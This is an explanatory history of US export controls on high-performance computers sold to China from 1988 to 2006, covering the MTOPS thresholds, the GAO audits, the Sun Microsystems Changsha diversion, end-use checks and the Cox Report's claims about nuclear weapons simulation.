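# US supercomputer exports to China in the 1990s: MTOPS thresholds, the Cox Report and today's AI chip controls

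## The MTOPS threshold and why it kept rising, 1988 to 2006

High-performance computers (HPCs) are machines so fast that governments specially control their export. Car makers use them to model crashes, weather services use them to forecast storms, and nuclear weapons laboratories also use them. In the 1990s American companies dominated the world market for HPCs and wanted to sell more to China. US officials decided which sales needed a license by comparing a machine's calculated speed, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), with a legal threshold. Between 1988 and 2002 they raised the threshold for China from 12.5 to 190,000 MTOPS. Supporters of the increases argued that ordinary computers were becoming so fast that nobody could enforce a lower limit. Critics replied that the government was allowing the sale of machines useful for weapons without first finding out what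 China could do with them.

Weapons designers want fast computers because simulations can replace experiments that are impossible or forbidden. According to *High Performance Computers*, a chapter of the report that a House committee under Christopher Cox released in 1999, a full three-dimensional model of a nuclear warhead's explosion needs a machine of a million MTOPS or more. Machines of 2,000 to 10,000 MTOPS are useful for two-dimensional models, which give rougher answers. Speed also lets a designer run one model many times, changing one value each time, and compare the results with data from old tests. But designers need more than speed. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress, note that simulations depend on closely guarded data from real explosions, and that the designers of the first atomic weapons worked with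 slide rules.

### How the regulations turned a machine into a number

The MTOPS figure came from a formula called composite theoretical performance (CTP). A technical note in the Export Administration Regulations' *Commerce Control List* (2001) gives the calculation in three steps. The basic unit of the calculation is the computing element, typically the part of a processor that does arithmetic.

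The exporter first finds each element's calculating rate, R. For floating-point arithmetic, the kind that scientific work mostly uses, R is 1 divided by the time in microseconds that an addition or a multiplication takes, whichever is faster. Whole-number additions count a third as much.

Next comes an adjustment for word length, the number of bits (WL) in the numbers the element handles:

TP = R × (1/3 + WL/96)

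TP is the element's theoretical performance. The bracketed term equals 1 at 64 bits and 2/3 at 32 bits, so a machine working with less precise numbers gets a lower score.

In the last step the exporter adds the elements together, fastest first, and discounts every one after the first:

CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ

Each C is 0.75 if the elements share memory. If they have separate memories and specially designed links, C starts at 0.75 and falls in stages to 0.30 for every element beyond the 256th. Slow links reduce C further.

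Take a 500-megahertz processor that completes one 64-bit floating-point addition per clock cycle. A cycle lasts 0.002 microseconds, so R is 500, the word-length factor is 1 and TP is 500. Four such processors sharing memory come to 500 + 3 × 0.75 × 500, or 1,625 MTOPS. Under the 1996 rules that machine could go to China without a license, because the lowest limit was 2,000. Now replace the chips with others that run twice as fast. The same four-processor design scores 3,250 and crosses the line. (Many real chips scored higher than this, since an element that adds and multiplies in the same cycle counts as two.)

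Exporters did not add up the performance of computers joined by a local area network, and this exclusion mattered more than any of the coefficients. Seventy networked workstations counted as seventy small computers for licensing purposes, whatever the buyer meant to do with them.

### Fourteen years of increases

The United States at first set its limits with other Western governments through the Coordinating Committee (CoCom), founded in 1949 and based in Paris. Members agreed which goods could go to the Soviet bloc, and any member could block another's sale. CoCom ended in March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, leaves licensing decisions to each government, so one member can sell what another has refused to sell.

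A second agreement covered the fastest machines. In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two main makers of supercomputers, agreed to coordinate their sales to other countries. In 1993 the US government decided to raise the threshold that defined a supercomputer from 195 MTOPS to 2,000. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, Japan objected and would accept no more than 1,500, and the Commerce Department adopted that figure in February 1994.

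| Announced or published | Limit for China, in MTOPS | In effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | License from 12.5; supercomputers start at 195 | 1988 |
| February 1994 | Supercomputers start at 1,500 | 1994 |
| April 1994 | Civilian buyers free of individual licenses up to 1,000 | 1994 |
| October 1995 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian buyers | January 1996 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 for military buyers, 12,300 for civilian buyers | February 2000 |
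| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers | By August 2000 |
| August 30, 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | At once |
| January 2001 | 85,000 for all buyers | 2001 |
| January 2, 2002 | 190,000 for all buyers | March 2002 |
| December 2005 | New measure: 0.75 weighted teraflops | April 24, 2006 |

The 12.5 MTOPS listed for 1988 may be a later conversion of an older limit. The Cox committee's chapter gives the 1988 limits in MTOPS, but *Export Controls* (2000), an audit for Congress by the General Accounting Office (GAO), dates the Commerce Department's use of the measure to 1991. The 1,500 MTOPS listed for 1994 defined a supercomputer and was not an allowance for China. Under the rules of January 1995, a supercomputer for China still needed a license, which officials were generally to refuse. The February 2000 date for the July 1999 increases is when they took effect, after a six-month wait,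 according to McLoughlin and Fergusson.

The license limit rose immediately in August 2000, but the separate threshold for giving the Commerce Department advance notice of sales, a requirement Congress had created in 1997, did not rise to 28,000 MTOPS until February 26, 2001. McLoughlin and Fergusson say the 2002 increase took effect on March 5, but the Bureau of Export Administration published the rule, *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2002), on March 8.

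From 12.5 to 190,000 is a factor of about 15,000, or roughly one doubling a year for fourteen years.

### The rule of January 1996

The increase President Clinton announced on October 5, 1995 caused the most trouble. The Commerce Department's rule of January 25, 1996 sorted countries into four tiers. The 28 countries in Tier 1, including Canada, Japan and the countries of Western Europe, could buy any computer without a license. Tier 2 covered 106 countries, including South Korea, Poland and Latin American countries, and their buyers needed a license only for computers above 10,000 MTOPS. China was in Tier 3 with Russia, India, Pakistan and 46 others. Tier 4 amounted to an embargo on seven countries, including Iran, Iraq and North Korea.

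Defense Department officials assigned countries to tiers using six criteria, including weapons programs, membership in nonproliferation agreements, the quality of a country's own export controls and its relations with the United States. They drew partly on a ranking of every country by its proliferation record. They put China in Tier 3 even though that ranking placed it at the highest level of risk.

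Tier 3 had two limits. Sales to buyers connected with the military or with nuclear, chemical, biological or missile work needed a license above 2,000 MTOPS, while sales to civilian buyers needed one only above 7,000. Between those limits, the license requirement depended on which kind of buyer the customer was, and the seller had to make that judgment. Exporters had to screen the customer and the intended use, decide whether they qualified for a license exception (a standing permission to export without an individual license), and keep records for the Commerce Department.

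The change also made violations harder to prove. Before 1996, exporting an HPC without a license to any country except Japan was evidence of an offense. Afterwards, according to the Cox committee's chapter, the Commerce Department had to show that the exporter had misused the license exception and knew, or had reason to know, that the buyer was doing military or weapons work.

GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), an earlier audit, measured the effect on licensing. The Commerce Department approved 395 HPC license applications in fiscal 1995 and 42 in fiscal 1997, while applications fell from 459 to 125. Almost 96 percent of HPC exports over two years went out without an individual license. GAO did not attribute the whole change to the new rule. It also reported an objection from officials and the industry that companies selling to China often could not tell a civilian customer from a military one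 without information that only the government had. Congress partly addressed this problem in the 1997 law, which gave federal agencies ten days to object to a planned sale.

### The Stanford study and the audit of 1998

The main evidence for the 1996 limits came from a Stanford University study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense Departments. Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart released it as *Building on the Basics* in November 1995, a month after Clinton's announcement, though officials had already drawn on its findings. *Building on the Basics* concluded that American computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already "uncontrollable" worldwide and that machines of up to 7,000 would become so by 1997. It also found that many of the Pentagon's national security applications ran at about 7,000 MTOPS, or at 10,000 and above. These findings made 7,000 look like a natural threshold,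 because controlling computers below it was hopeless but controls above it could still protect important applications.

The Stanford team judged whether a type of computer was uncontrollable by weighing how hard it was to track against how much government and industry would pay to track it. They named six factors that affect the difficulty: the machine's power, its physical size, how easily an owner can upgrade it, how many units are sold, whether makers sell directly or through resellers, and the price of the cheapest version. They also proposed a rule of thumb that a model can no longer be controlled after about two years on the open market, because customers replace it with a newer one and the maker loses track of the old machines.

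GAO found the general argument plausible but its details unsupported. The study offered no empirical evidence that machines at the stated speeds could not be controlled. It called the cost of control intolerable but never estimated it. The number of units at which tracking became difficult could be anywhere from 200 to several thousand. The two departments had asked for an assessment of what countries of concern could do with HPCs, but the study described only American military uses. Goodman told GAO that the government did not collect the data needed for the assessment.

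A former Defense Department official said the department had made no threat assessment because nobody had asked for one. Scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories had gathered information on how other countries could use high-performance computers to design nuclear weapons, but officials did not use it in making the decision. The National Security Agency, once an active reviewer of computer licenses, had withdrawn from the debate by 1995, citing concern for the health of the American computer industry. Officials could not tell GAO why they had set the military limit at 2,000 MTOPS when their own study had concluded that computers below 4,000 MTOPS could not be controlled.

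GAO then looked at foreign availability, meaning whether a buyer could get a comparable machine from a supplier outside US control. It concluded that Tier 3 countries could not readily obtain machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources without restrictions. Subsidiaries of American companies dominated sales abroad. Of three Japanese competitors, two reported no sales to Tier 3 countries and the third supplied no usable figures. One German company had made several such sales, and a British one had never sold outside the European Union. Japan, Germany and Britain all had their own export controls. China's Galaxy and Dawning machines, which relied on American technology, ran at about 2,500 MTOPS by American estimates. China had announced a 13,000-MTOPS Galaxy, but US officials could not confirm this.

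The Commerce Department called foreign availability a Cold War concept that made little sense in open, global markets. In response, GAO quoted the department's own annual report of March 1998, in which it had called setting limits above foreign availability "the key to effective export controls". GAO's point was fair, but the two sides were partly addressing different questions. GAO had asked whether China could buy equivalent machines elsewhere, which it mostly could not, while the Stanford team had asked whether Washington could keep track of American machines once thousands were in circulation. Neither side had the figures on leakage and enforcement costs needed to answer the second question. GAO showed that the government had acted without evidence, but it remained unknown whether control at 4,000 MTOPS would have worked.

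In April 1998, Goodman and Wolcott, now writing with Patrick Homer, suggested that officials rate each machine at the highest speed its owner could reach by adding processors, instead of its speed when shipped. They made no progress on the question GAO had pressed, of which countries could use HPCs productively for which weapons work. They had asked the national security agencies and received few answers.

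### Faster chips and cheap clusters

Soon after 1995, low limits became hard to maintain, partly because ordinary chips were getting much faster. According to the Cox committee, a Cray supercomputer's processor was about 200 times as fast as the best mass-produced microprocessor in 1988, but little more than three times as fast a decade later. By 2004, new desktop computers rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, and many exceeded the 1996 limit for civilian buyers in China.

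Officials came to base the threshold on chip makers' sales plans. In August 2000 the industry expected an eight-processor machine of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available early the next year, and the government set the new limit at 28,000. In 2002 it chose 190,000, reportedly because a popular server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips reached that figure. This was reasonable, since nobody can track products that leave the factory by the tens of thousands each month, but it meant that the limit was not based on any judgment about weapons. The 1997 law required the president to report on all potential military uses at each new level. GAO found that the August 2000 report mentioned 22 of the 172 applications that the second Stanford study had listed as running at up to 28,000 MTOPS. Forty-seven of the 172 ran between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range that the new limit had just freed.

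The other development was the cluster, many ordinary computers networked to work on one problem. In April 1998 staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory built a cluster called Avalon in four days. It had 70 processors, all commodity personal-computer technology, and cost $150,000. It was rated at 37,905 MTOPS, about 540 per processor and more than five times the limit for civilian buyers in China. A Chinese institute that bought the same parts would have needed no license under the speed limits, because no single item came near 2,000 MTOPS and the rules did not add together the ratings of networked machines.

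Such a rating was of uncertain value. In October 1997, experts from computer makers, including IBM, Intel, Sun and Silicon Graphics/Cray, met specialists from the National Security Agency, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and other government bodies to discuss measures of performance. Most of them agreed that a network of workstations could not replace a properly designed high-performance computer. Some problems would run well on a network, but others important to national security would require major software rewrites, and for many "no amount of software redesign" would make the network competitive. Even a government that had collected the processors would need several years to develop the programs, and by then the best computers would be about ten times faster.

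Parallel machines lose speed when one processor needs data that another holds, because it may have to wait. Programs tuned for a Cray-type vector machine, which streams long rows of numbers through custom-built processors, reached 80 to 90 percent of its peak speed, according to the Cox committee's chapter; programs on parallel machines typically reached 10 to 20 percent. By those percentages, Avalon, rated at 37,905 MTOPS, could do the useful work of a vector machine rated between about 4,200 and 9,500. That estimate is crude and probably generous, since a cluster's network is slower than the links inside a purpose-built parallel machine. Yet even the lower figure is twice the limit for military buyers at the time.

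Later evidence strengthened the case that clusters could substitute for single large machines. By February 2000 Livermore had confirmed that builders using readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS. Its analysts estimated that such systems could achieve up to a third of the performance of the best parallel computers, for 10 to 30 percent more than the price of the machines in the cluster. They warned that controls that overlooked clusters gave "a false sense of security". Los Alamos officials told GAO that people in China and India had the skill to build them. Running a cluster was harder than building one, because without a vendor's software the staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand, but both countries had plenty of cheap skilled labor. The experts of 1997 still had a point about problems that can't be split into parts, but for other work a limit on single machines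 was no longer much of an obstacle.

### The end of MTOPS

GAO's audit of December 2000 called the control system ineffective for this reason and the measure itself outdated. A CTP rating depended heavily on a chip's clock rate and did not account for how fast data moved between processor and memory. Experts who met in December 1997 had already found that delivered performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two. A Commerce Department advisory committee had looked at alternatives, such as counting processors or using a standard benchmark program, but none dealt with clusters.

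Two reports in 2001 recommended abandoning MTOPS but differed on what should follow. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, thought that software controls were a more reliable way to hold back Tier 3 countries. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, argued that no hardware measure would work and that the government should stop controlling computers by speed.

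In January 2001, days before leaving office, Clinton also said that he favored ending the controls and kept them only because the 1997 law required him to. In May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the law's computer provisions, so the threshold stayed, but the government later changed the unit used to measure it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced CTP with adjusted peak performance from April 24, 2006, following an agreement among the Wassenaar countries in December 2005.

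The bureau conceded that CTP had rated low-cost commodity systems as equal to specialized vector machines. CTP had also inflated the scores of ordinary chips, by as much as a factor of two, because it counted arithmetic on very short numbers. If the 500-megahertz processor in the earlier example could also do eight 8-bit additions in one cycle, as many multimedia chips could, those additions alone would score about 556 MTOPS, more than its score of 500 for scientific arithmetic.

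Adjusted peak performance counts only floating-point operations on numbers of 64 bits or more, in trillions per second. The total is multiplied by 0.9 for vector processors and by 0.3 for others. With the limit at 0.75, a vector machine needed a license if its peak exceeded about 0.83 trillion operations per second, and an ordinary parallel machine needed one if its peak exceeded 2.5 trillion. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained the choice of 0.75 by pointing to the clusters of commodity parts that China already had on the list of the world's 500 fastest computers.

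## The computers sold to China, the Changsha case and the checks on use

Sales of HPCs to China rose soon after the January 1996 rule relaxed licensing for civilian buyers. The Cox committee counted 23 unlicensed exports of machines above 2,000 MTOPS in 1996, 123 in 1997 and 434 in the first nine months of 1998. It added 23 machines for which the government had approved licenses, and concluded that China might have received 603 American HPCs.

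The 434 machines of 1998 were intended exports that sellers had notified the Commerce Department of, and the committee did not establish how many left the country. Its account of the 23 licenses is inconsistent. The committee dates them to between 1994 and 1998 in one passage, but in another it takes them from records that end in September 1997 and still includes two approved in 1998. It also puts all 23 between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS, but lists those same two above 11,000. These inconsistencies hardly affect the total, since licensed machines made up less than 4 percent of it.

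Most of the computers were slow for their class. About 77 percent ran below 4,000 MTOPS, a level at which the Stanford team had already thought control hopeless. The committee counted 388 machines in this group, which is 77 percent of about 504, so the percentage cannot cover all 603. The 434 machines from 1998 were worth $96.9 million, or about $223,000 on average.

Exports to China seem to have grown fastest at the end of 1997. William Reinsch, the Commerce Department's under secretary for exports, told a House subcommittee that 46 of the 1,100 machines sold worldwide by March of that year had gone to China, according to Howard Diamond's 1997 *Arms Control Today* article, *Congress Considers Tightening Export Controls for Supercomputers*. GAO counted 77 by the end of September. If those figures are compatible with the committee's, nearly half of the exports of 1996 and 1997 took place in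 the last three months of 1997.

The buyers included organizations that developed missiles, spacecraft, submarines and military communications. The committee thought some might have diverted their machines to unauthorized uses, but it had little information on how any of the machines were being used. The White House's *Response to the Report of the Select Committee* (1999) said that the administration had licensed no HPCs to China for military purposes. That statement covered only the 23 licensed machines, since for the other 580 the seller had decided whether the buyer was civilian.

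### The server that went to Changsha

That decision could go wrong, as shown by the sale of an E5000 server made by Sun Microsystems, a Californian company. The server was rated at about 2,700 MTOPS, and at that speed a sale to China needed a license only if the buyer was military.

On December 26, 1996, by the committee's account, a Hong Kong reseller called Automated Systems sold the server to an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences that specialized in parallel processing. Before delivery, ownership passed to the Changsha Institute of Science and Technology in Hunan province. The server left the United States in early February 1997. According to charges that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, later settled with Sun, the company's freight forwarder had declared Hong Kong as the final destination. The Bureau of Export Administration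 (2001), as the office was then called, alleged that Automated Systems sent the server on to Changsha around March 19.

Investigators were asking questions by the end of that month. The department alleged that Sun's Hong Kong subsidiary caused them to receive a false statement, which named the user as a "China Scientific Inst." and the purpose as "city electricity". In June, Automated Systems told Sun that it had believed the Changsha institute was a college under the Ministry of Education in "Wuhan Province". Wuhan is a city, in a different province from Changsha. In July, the bureau subpoenaed Sun's records. A Sun employee then changed the stated use on a compliance letter from "Education Only" to "Electricity City", which matched the March statement, and Sun handed over the altered letter.

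Meanwhile a commercial officer at the American embassy in Beijing asked China's foreign trade ministry about the institute. The ministry denied that the institute had any link to the military. Later an official called back and said that the real buyer was the Yuanwang Corporation, that Sun had known of Yuanwang's military ties, that the end-use statements were fictitious, and that the Changsha institute did not exist. Yuanwang reportedly belonged to the Commission on Science, Technology, and Industry for National Defense, a state body. The ministry refused to help recover the server, but Sun sought its return, and it arrived back in the United States on November 6, 1997.

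The institute did exist. The Bureau of Industry and Security's settlement with Sun included the institute's street address and another name for it, the National University of Defense Technology. According to the bureau's *Sun Microsystems, Inc. Settles Charges over Unlicensed Exports* (2003), the institute's courses specialized in missile and rocket development.

That announcement, on December 15, 2003, closed the case more than six years after the server was returned to the United States. Sun settled 24 charges, most of them about paperwork and two about servers sold to the Egyptian army. The bureau announced a fine of $269,000 for Sun, but the settlement agreement lists $264,000, the legal maximum of $11,000 for each charge. Two Hong Kong subsidiaries paid $11,000 each, and Automated Systems paid $22,000. The bureau also imposed a one-year ban on Sun's exports but suspended it, so Sun could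 keep exporting. Sun and Automated Systems neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

Only three of Sun's 24 charges concerned Changsha. If each is counted at $11,000, those charges and the fines on the subsidiaries and the reseller total $77,000, about a third of the average price of the machines notified for China in 1998. Penalties that small could not have deterred a large company, although the threat of losing its export rights might have.

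Sellers did have trouble knowing who their customers were. According to Diamond's article, until June 1997 the Commerce Department had publicly named only two organizations as buyers of concern under the policy, one in Israel and one in India. Reinsch explained that naming more could expose intelligence sources. On June 30 the department published 13 names, some of them Chinese. But a fuller list would not have caught a sale whose papers named the wrong institute, and a lack of information does not explain why a letter was altered.

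The university was involved in a far larger case decades later. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$140 million penalty for illegal exports* (2025) describes how the software company Cadence exported chip-design tools to the Chinese military university, which helped develop supercomputers capable of simulating nuclear explosions. The Bureau of Industry and Security found that Cadence had also dealt with companies linked to the university.

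The other China violations the committee listed were older. New World Transtechnology was fined $10,000 for selling computers to a nuclear equipment factory, Compaq paid $55,000 and Digital Creations $800,000 for exporting without licenses, and Lansing Technologies pleaded guilty to a similar charge. The shipments with known dates took place in 1992 and 1993, under the stricter rules, so they don't show that the 1996 change increased cheating.

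### The law of November 1997

Congress had a more alarming example in Russia than in Changsha. Early in 1997 Russia's atomic energy ministry announced that it had acquired five American supercomputers, four from Silicon Graphics and one from IBM, to help maintain its nuclear weapons without tests. The buyers had said they would use the machines to model soil and water pollution. The machines ran at 4,400 and 10,000 MTOPS. GAO later counted 17 computers illegally sent to one Russian weapons laboratory. In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 counts and paid $8.5 million, the maximum fine. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, Washington first demanded the IBM machines back, but after two years of talks it accepted their transfer to a commercial computing center in the same closed city.

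On June 19, 1997, the House voted 332 to 88 to require the government's written approval for every sale of 2,000 MTOPS or more to a Tier 3 country. The Senate rejected a similar proposal and asked only for a study by GAO. The final text, in the annual defense authorization act, was a compromise between the two. President Clinton signed it on November 18, after two veto threats, according to the Arms Control Association's *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened*. The House did not create the Cox committee until 1998, so McLoughlin and Fergusson cannot be right to present the law as partly a response to the Cox report.

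Under the law, a company had to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. Officials at Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency then had ten days to review the sale. The company could ship unless one of them objected, in which case it had to apply for a license. The Commerce Department also had to visit every exported machine above the threshold, licensed or not. The president could raise the notification threshold, but only six months after sending Congress a written justification, which was a long delay when the license limits were doubling about once a year.

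Objections were rare. *High Performance Computers*, the Commerce Department's review of its 1998 controls, lists eleven contested notifications from fiscal 1998, of which eight ended in licenses and three in denials. Those eleven are equal to less than 3 percent of the 434 notifications for China alone. Other objections may have ended with a withdrawn application, but the system clearly let most sales through.

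One reason, according to a Defense Department study of November 1998, was that officials assumed a buyer was legitimate if they had no information about it. The study considered this assumption probably correct in most cases but saw no way to check it. It also found loopholes. A foreign buyer could appoint an American agent to file the notice, and an agent who knew nothing of the real use could truthfully report nothing suspicious. A buyer could also order a machine below the license limit and later add processors too slow to need a notice of their own. When GAO asked federal agencies whether any country of concern had upgraded American machines this way, they produced no evidence that one had.

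### What a visit could establish

Notification relied on what sellers and buyers wrote down, so the visits were needed to catch any lies. China had refused them since the early 1980s as an infringement of its sovereignty. It agreed to them in June 1998, while Clinton was there, but on conditions that the Cox committee thought made the agreement useless.

According to the committee, American requests for a visit were not binding, and the Chinese side decided whether and when one took place. A Chinese ministry would carry out the check, and American diplomats could attend only by invitation. No visit could take place more than six months after a computer arrived. The committee could not publish more details because the administration said China would object.

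The agreement also did not cover most of the computers. It excluded exports made before June 26, 1998, so the department ruled out visits to computers sold in the law's first seven months. Most later sales were also excluded because they did not meet the agreement's terms. Reinsch planned to have exporters obtain end-use certificates from the Chinese government, which would bring more sales under the agreement, but the Chinese office responsible reportedly had a staff of five. By November 12, 1998, American officials had completed one visit and had another pending.

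The White House defended the agreement, saying it had long sought it and was working to strengthen it, and doubted that any country would accept inspections without notice. GAO's findings gave this argument some support, since Britain, Germany and France also kept American inspectors out, carrying out the checks themselves and reporting the results. But Washington had much more reason to doubt a Chinese report than a British one, as the Chinese foreign trade ministry's changing story about Changsha had shown.

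Access did improve. In January 2002, Michael Garcia, the Commerce Department official in charge of export enforcement, testified that the department's own attaché in Beijing conducted the checks in China and that there had been 42 in the past year. His testimony appears in *Commerce Official Cites Need for New Export Administration Act* (2002), published by the State Department's office of International Information Programs. But the backlog had reached about 700 inspections, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, and Chinese authorities had denied access to some advanced computers with possible military uses. At 42 checks a year, the backlog would have taken almost 17 years to clear if all 700 machines had been in China.

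Many of those 700 were no longer worth a visit. Garcia's staff read the law to mean that raising the threshold removed the duty to inspect future exports, but not computers already sold under a lower one. Inspectors therefore still had to inspect computers that anyone could now export freely, which left less time for the buyers who worried them.

Even a completed visit established only where a computer was. Energy Department laboratory staff told GAO that hiding a machine's real use was easy, and the officials who made the visits had no computer training. An expert could have examined the data on the machine, but that would have been very expensive and far more intrusive than China was likely to allow. For licensed machines, the government could impose up to 36 conditions, including daily inspection of usage logs and quarterly audits by an outside consultant. Commerce officials told GAO that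 they no longer reviewed such logs, had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring. They considered compliance the exporter's responsibility.

Location checks could still reveal that a computer had gone to the wrong place, though not that a computer at its stated location was being misused. An inspector who visited the Academy of Sciences institute named in the first Changsha sale, for example, would have found no server.

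McLoughlin and Fergusson report that in January 1999 the Commerce Department argued against visiting every site, as Congress had asked. It said that doing so regardless of the buyer's business or how often inspectors had already been there would be ineffective and wasteful. The later backlog supports this argument. The alternative was to visit only the most suspicious buyers, but the 1998 terms let China refuse those visits. Neither approach could work well without a better agreement, and in October 1999 Congress told the president to seek one.

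### Tags, recorders and software that expires

Engineers proposed doing some of the inspectors' work with devices inside the machine. In 1996 researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, described tags that would use satellite positioning, encryption and a wireless link to report where an exported item was. More elaborate tags could also report what the item was doing. Early versions of such tags were already used to monitor nuclear materials.

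Several other devices were in development by 1994:

- A sealed recorder, similar to an aircraft's black box, would write a permanent log of the computer's use.
- "Meltdown" software would stop the machine unless the manufacturer renewed it at fixed times.
- A restricted operating system would run only approved programs, which might suit a weather service or a bank.
- Auditing software would search large activity logs for the few events worth an expert's attention.

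A location tag would probably have exposed the Changsha diversion within days of the server's leaving Hong Kong. A recorder could show how a computer was used, which was harder to check than where it was, but someone had to collect and read the log, and the Commerce Department had stopped reading the logs it could already demand. Unlike visits, expiring software let the manufacturer impose a penalty from abroad, by withholding the next renewal.

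None of these devices became a general requirement for exports to China. Nobody had shown that they were cheap, could detect most illegal use and could withstand a determined owner. An owner with skilled programmers and physical possession of the computer had years to defeat them. The RAND researchers warned that tagging would require every seller of a technology to take part, and probably the buyers too, because customers would otherwise choose untagged products. They also thought that tagging suited physically large systems, which made it a poor fit for clusters.

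GAO found no government review of ways to deal with upgrades and clusters. In September 1998 it recommended that the Commerce Department evaluate several, including physically altering computers bound for Tier 3 countries so that their owners could not add processors. The Defense Department replied that it would consider further safeguards in its continuing review of export controls.

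## The Cox Report's finding on nuclear weapons and the dispute over it

The Cox committee made the strongest official claim about what China did with its computers. The House created the committee on June 18, 1998, with five Republicans and four Democrats, mainly to find out whether American satellite makers had helped China improve its missiles. According to *China's Technology Acquisitions*, a June 1999 Congressional Research Service summary for Congress, the members later widened their inquiry to computers and the alleged theft of nuclear warhead designs. They unanimously adopted a classified report on December 30, 1998, and released an 871-page declassified version on May 25, 1999. One of its eleven chapters covered computers, and most of the others dealt with satellites, missiles and espionage.

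### What the committee claimed

In *High Performance Computers*, the committee judged that China "has been using high performance computers for nuclear weapons applications". It did not say whether these computers were American. China had also assembled several machines of its own from American microprocessors, and the committee thought the latest might reach 10,000 MTOPS. The committee judged that China was "almost certain" to use American machines for nuclear weapons work in the future, but it said only that diversion was possible.

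The committee also made admissions that weaken these claims. It acknowledged that it had only limited information on how China used HPCs for any military purpose, that the precise usefulness of machines between 2,000 and 10,000 MTOPS was unclear, and that designing a nuclear warhead did not require an HPC.

In its published report, the Cox committee argued that China was "almost certain" to use American HPCs because it needed them. China signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996, so its designers would have to certify aging weapons without exploding any. That takes three-dimensional models, which in American experience require machines of millions of MTOPS. The argument establishes a motive, but those machines are about a hundred times as powerful as any that American companies had sold to China. The committee may have had better evidence that it could not publish.

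The Cox Report described other military uses, such as battlefield weather forecasts and radar processing, mostly as things China could do. GAO found that officials had no information on how particular countries would use high-performance computers to develop missiles or chemical, biological or conventional weapons. The government had studied the question country by country only for nuclear weapons.

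### What a warhead simulation needs

A warhead simulation divides the device into small cells and calculates, in tiny time steps, how pressure, heat and radiation pass between them. A two-dimensional model assumes that the warhead is symmetrical around an axis, so one slice can represent the whole. Suppose the model has 100 cells along each side. A slice then has 10,000 cells and a full three-dimensional model has a million, so each step takes about a hundred times as much calculation. The committee's figures have the same ratio, with 10,000 MTOPS at the top of the range for two-dimensional work and a million for three-dimensional work. A crack or a patch of corrosion on one side of a warhead breaks the symmetry, so simulating an aging weapon requires a three-dimensional model.

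Designers check a simulation by running it on a warhead they have already exploded and comparing the results with the test data. The more a new case differs from the old test, the less they can trust the calculation. A country that has conducted many tests can manage with a slower computer because its designers know where their simplifications hold. Under a test ban, designers get no new test data and must rely more on calculation.

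In September 1998 Thomas Cook of Los Alamos National Laboratory gave a House committee estimates of this trade-off, which appear in the printed edition of *High Performance Computers*. The figures are in MTOPS:

| Test data available | Rudimentary weapons | Intermediate weapons | Advanced and aging weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of both new and aged weapons | 200–400 | 200–400 | 400–10,000 |
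| One to six tests per class of warhead | 400–1,000 | 1,000–4,000 | 4,000–1,000,000 |
| Few tests, or none after parts had aged ten years | 400–4,000 | 4,000–10,000 | Over 1,000,000 |

Cook's table estimated that China, India and Pakistan would each need 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS for intermediate weapons. China appeared in all three rows for advanced weapons. It would need no more than 10,000 MTOPS if it had obtained American or Russian test codes, the programs that contain what those countries learned from their nuclear tests, up to a million for designs it had tested a few times, and more than a million for designs without test data. The committee conceded that it did not know where in this range China's needs fell.

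Export limits could do nothing at the bottom of the range, because a 400-MTOPS machine was slower than a single 500-megahertz processor, which anyone could buy. American sales were of little help at the top, where three-dimensional work required a million MTOPS. The two most powerful machines licensed for China, both in 1998, ran at between 11,000 and 12,800 MTOPS, at best about one-eightieth of that requirement.

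In 1995 the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that works for the Pentagon, advised that users short of computing power would still run their programs, but for longer or in less detail. Going by the ratings alone, a job that took one day on a machine rated at a million MTOPS would take 78 days on one rated at 12,800, provided it fitted into the slower machine's memory. Weapon designers might tolerate that for a single run, but not for the many runs they want.

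The machines China bought were better suited to work between these extremes. About three-quarters of them ran below 4,000 MTOPS, which is within Cook's range for intermediate weapons with some test data. China had tested smaller warheads between 1992 and 1996, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the committee thought that two-dimensional models might be enough to turn tested designs into usable weapons. Machines of 2,000 to 7,000 MTOPS would help with that. Help in finishing tested designs is the most plausible benefit China could have gained from the American sales, and it is much smaller than the ability to develop new warheads by computer.

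Even this benefit did not depend entirely on the sales. Livermore officials told the committee that any country could reach about 50,000 MTOPS by networking commercial parts, limited only by money. That was about four times the rating of the most powerful machine licensed for China. The software was harder to obtain, as the experts had warned in 1997.

### The Energy Department's study

The Energy Department, which runs the American weapons laboratories, completed a study of the question in June 1998. The House Committee on National Security had requested it six months earlier, nearly two years after the government raised the export limits. According to GAO, the study concluded that high-performance computers "would have the greatest potential impact on the Chinese nuclear program", particularly under a ban on all nuclear tests.

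China had enough test data to make simulation worthwhile but too little to manage without fast machines. Russia had less to gain because it had tested so much, although HPCs could add to its confidence in its stockpile. India and Pakistan might make better use of machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS now that they had data from their May 1998 tests. A country building its first nuclear weapons would choose simple designs, for which personal computers were adequate.

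The Cox committee attributed almost the same conclusion to the department, but cited an earlier intelligence note, dated May 6, 1998. Opponents of the exports took the June study further. *Helping Others Build the Bomb* (1998), an opinion article in the Washington Post, stated that China, India and Pakistan would need about four billion operations per second to improve their bomb designs, and that Washington had freed computers in just this range. GAO's account of the study does not support so firm a figure. In that account, a computer's value depended on the complexity of the weapon and, even more, on the availability of good test data.

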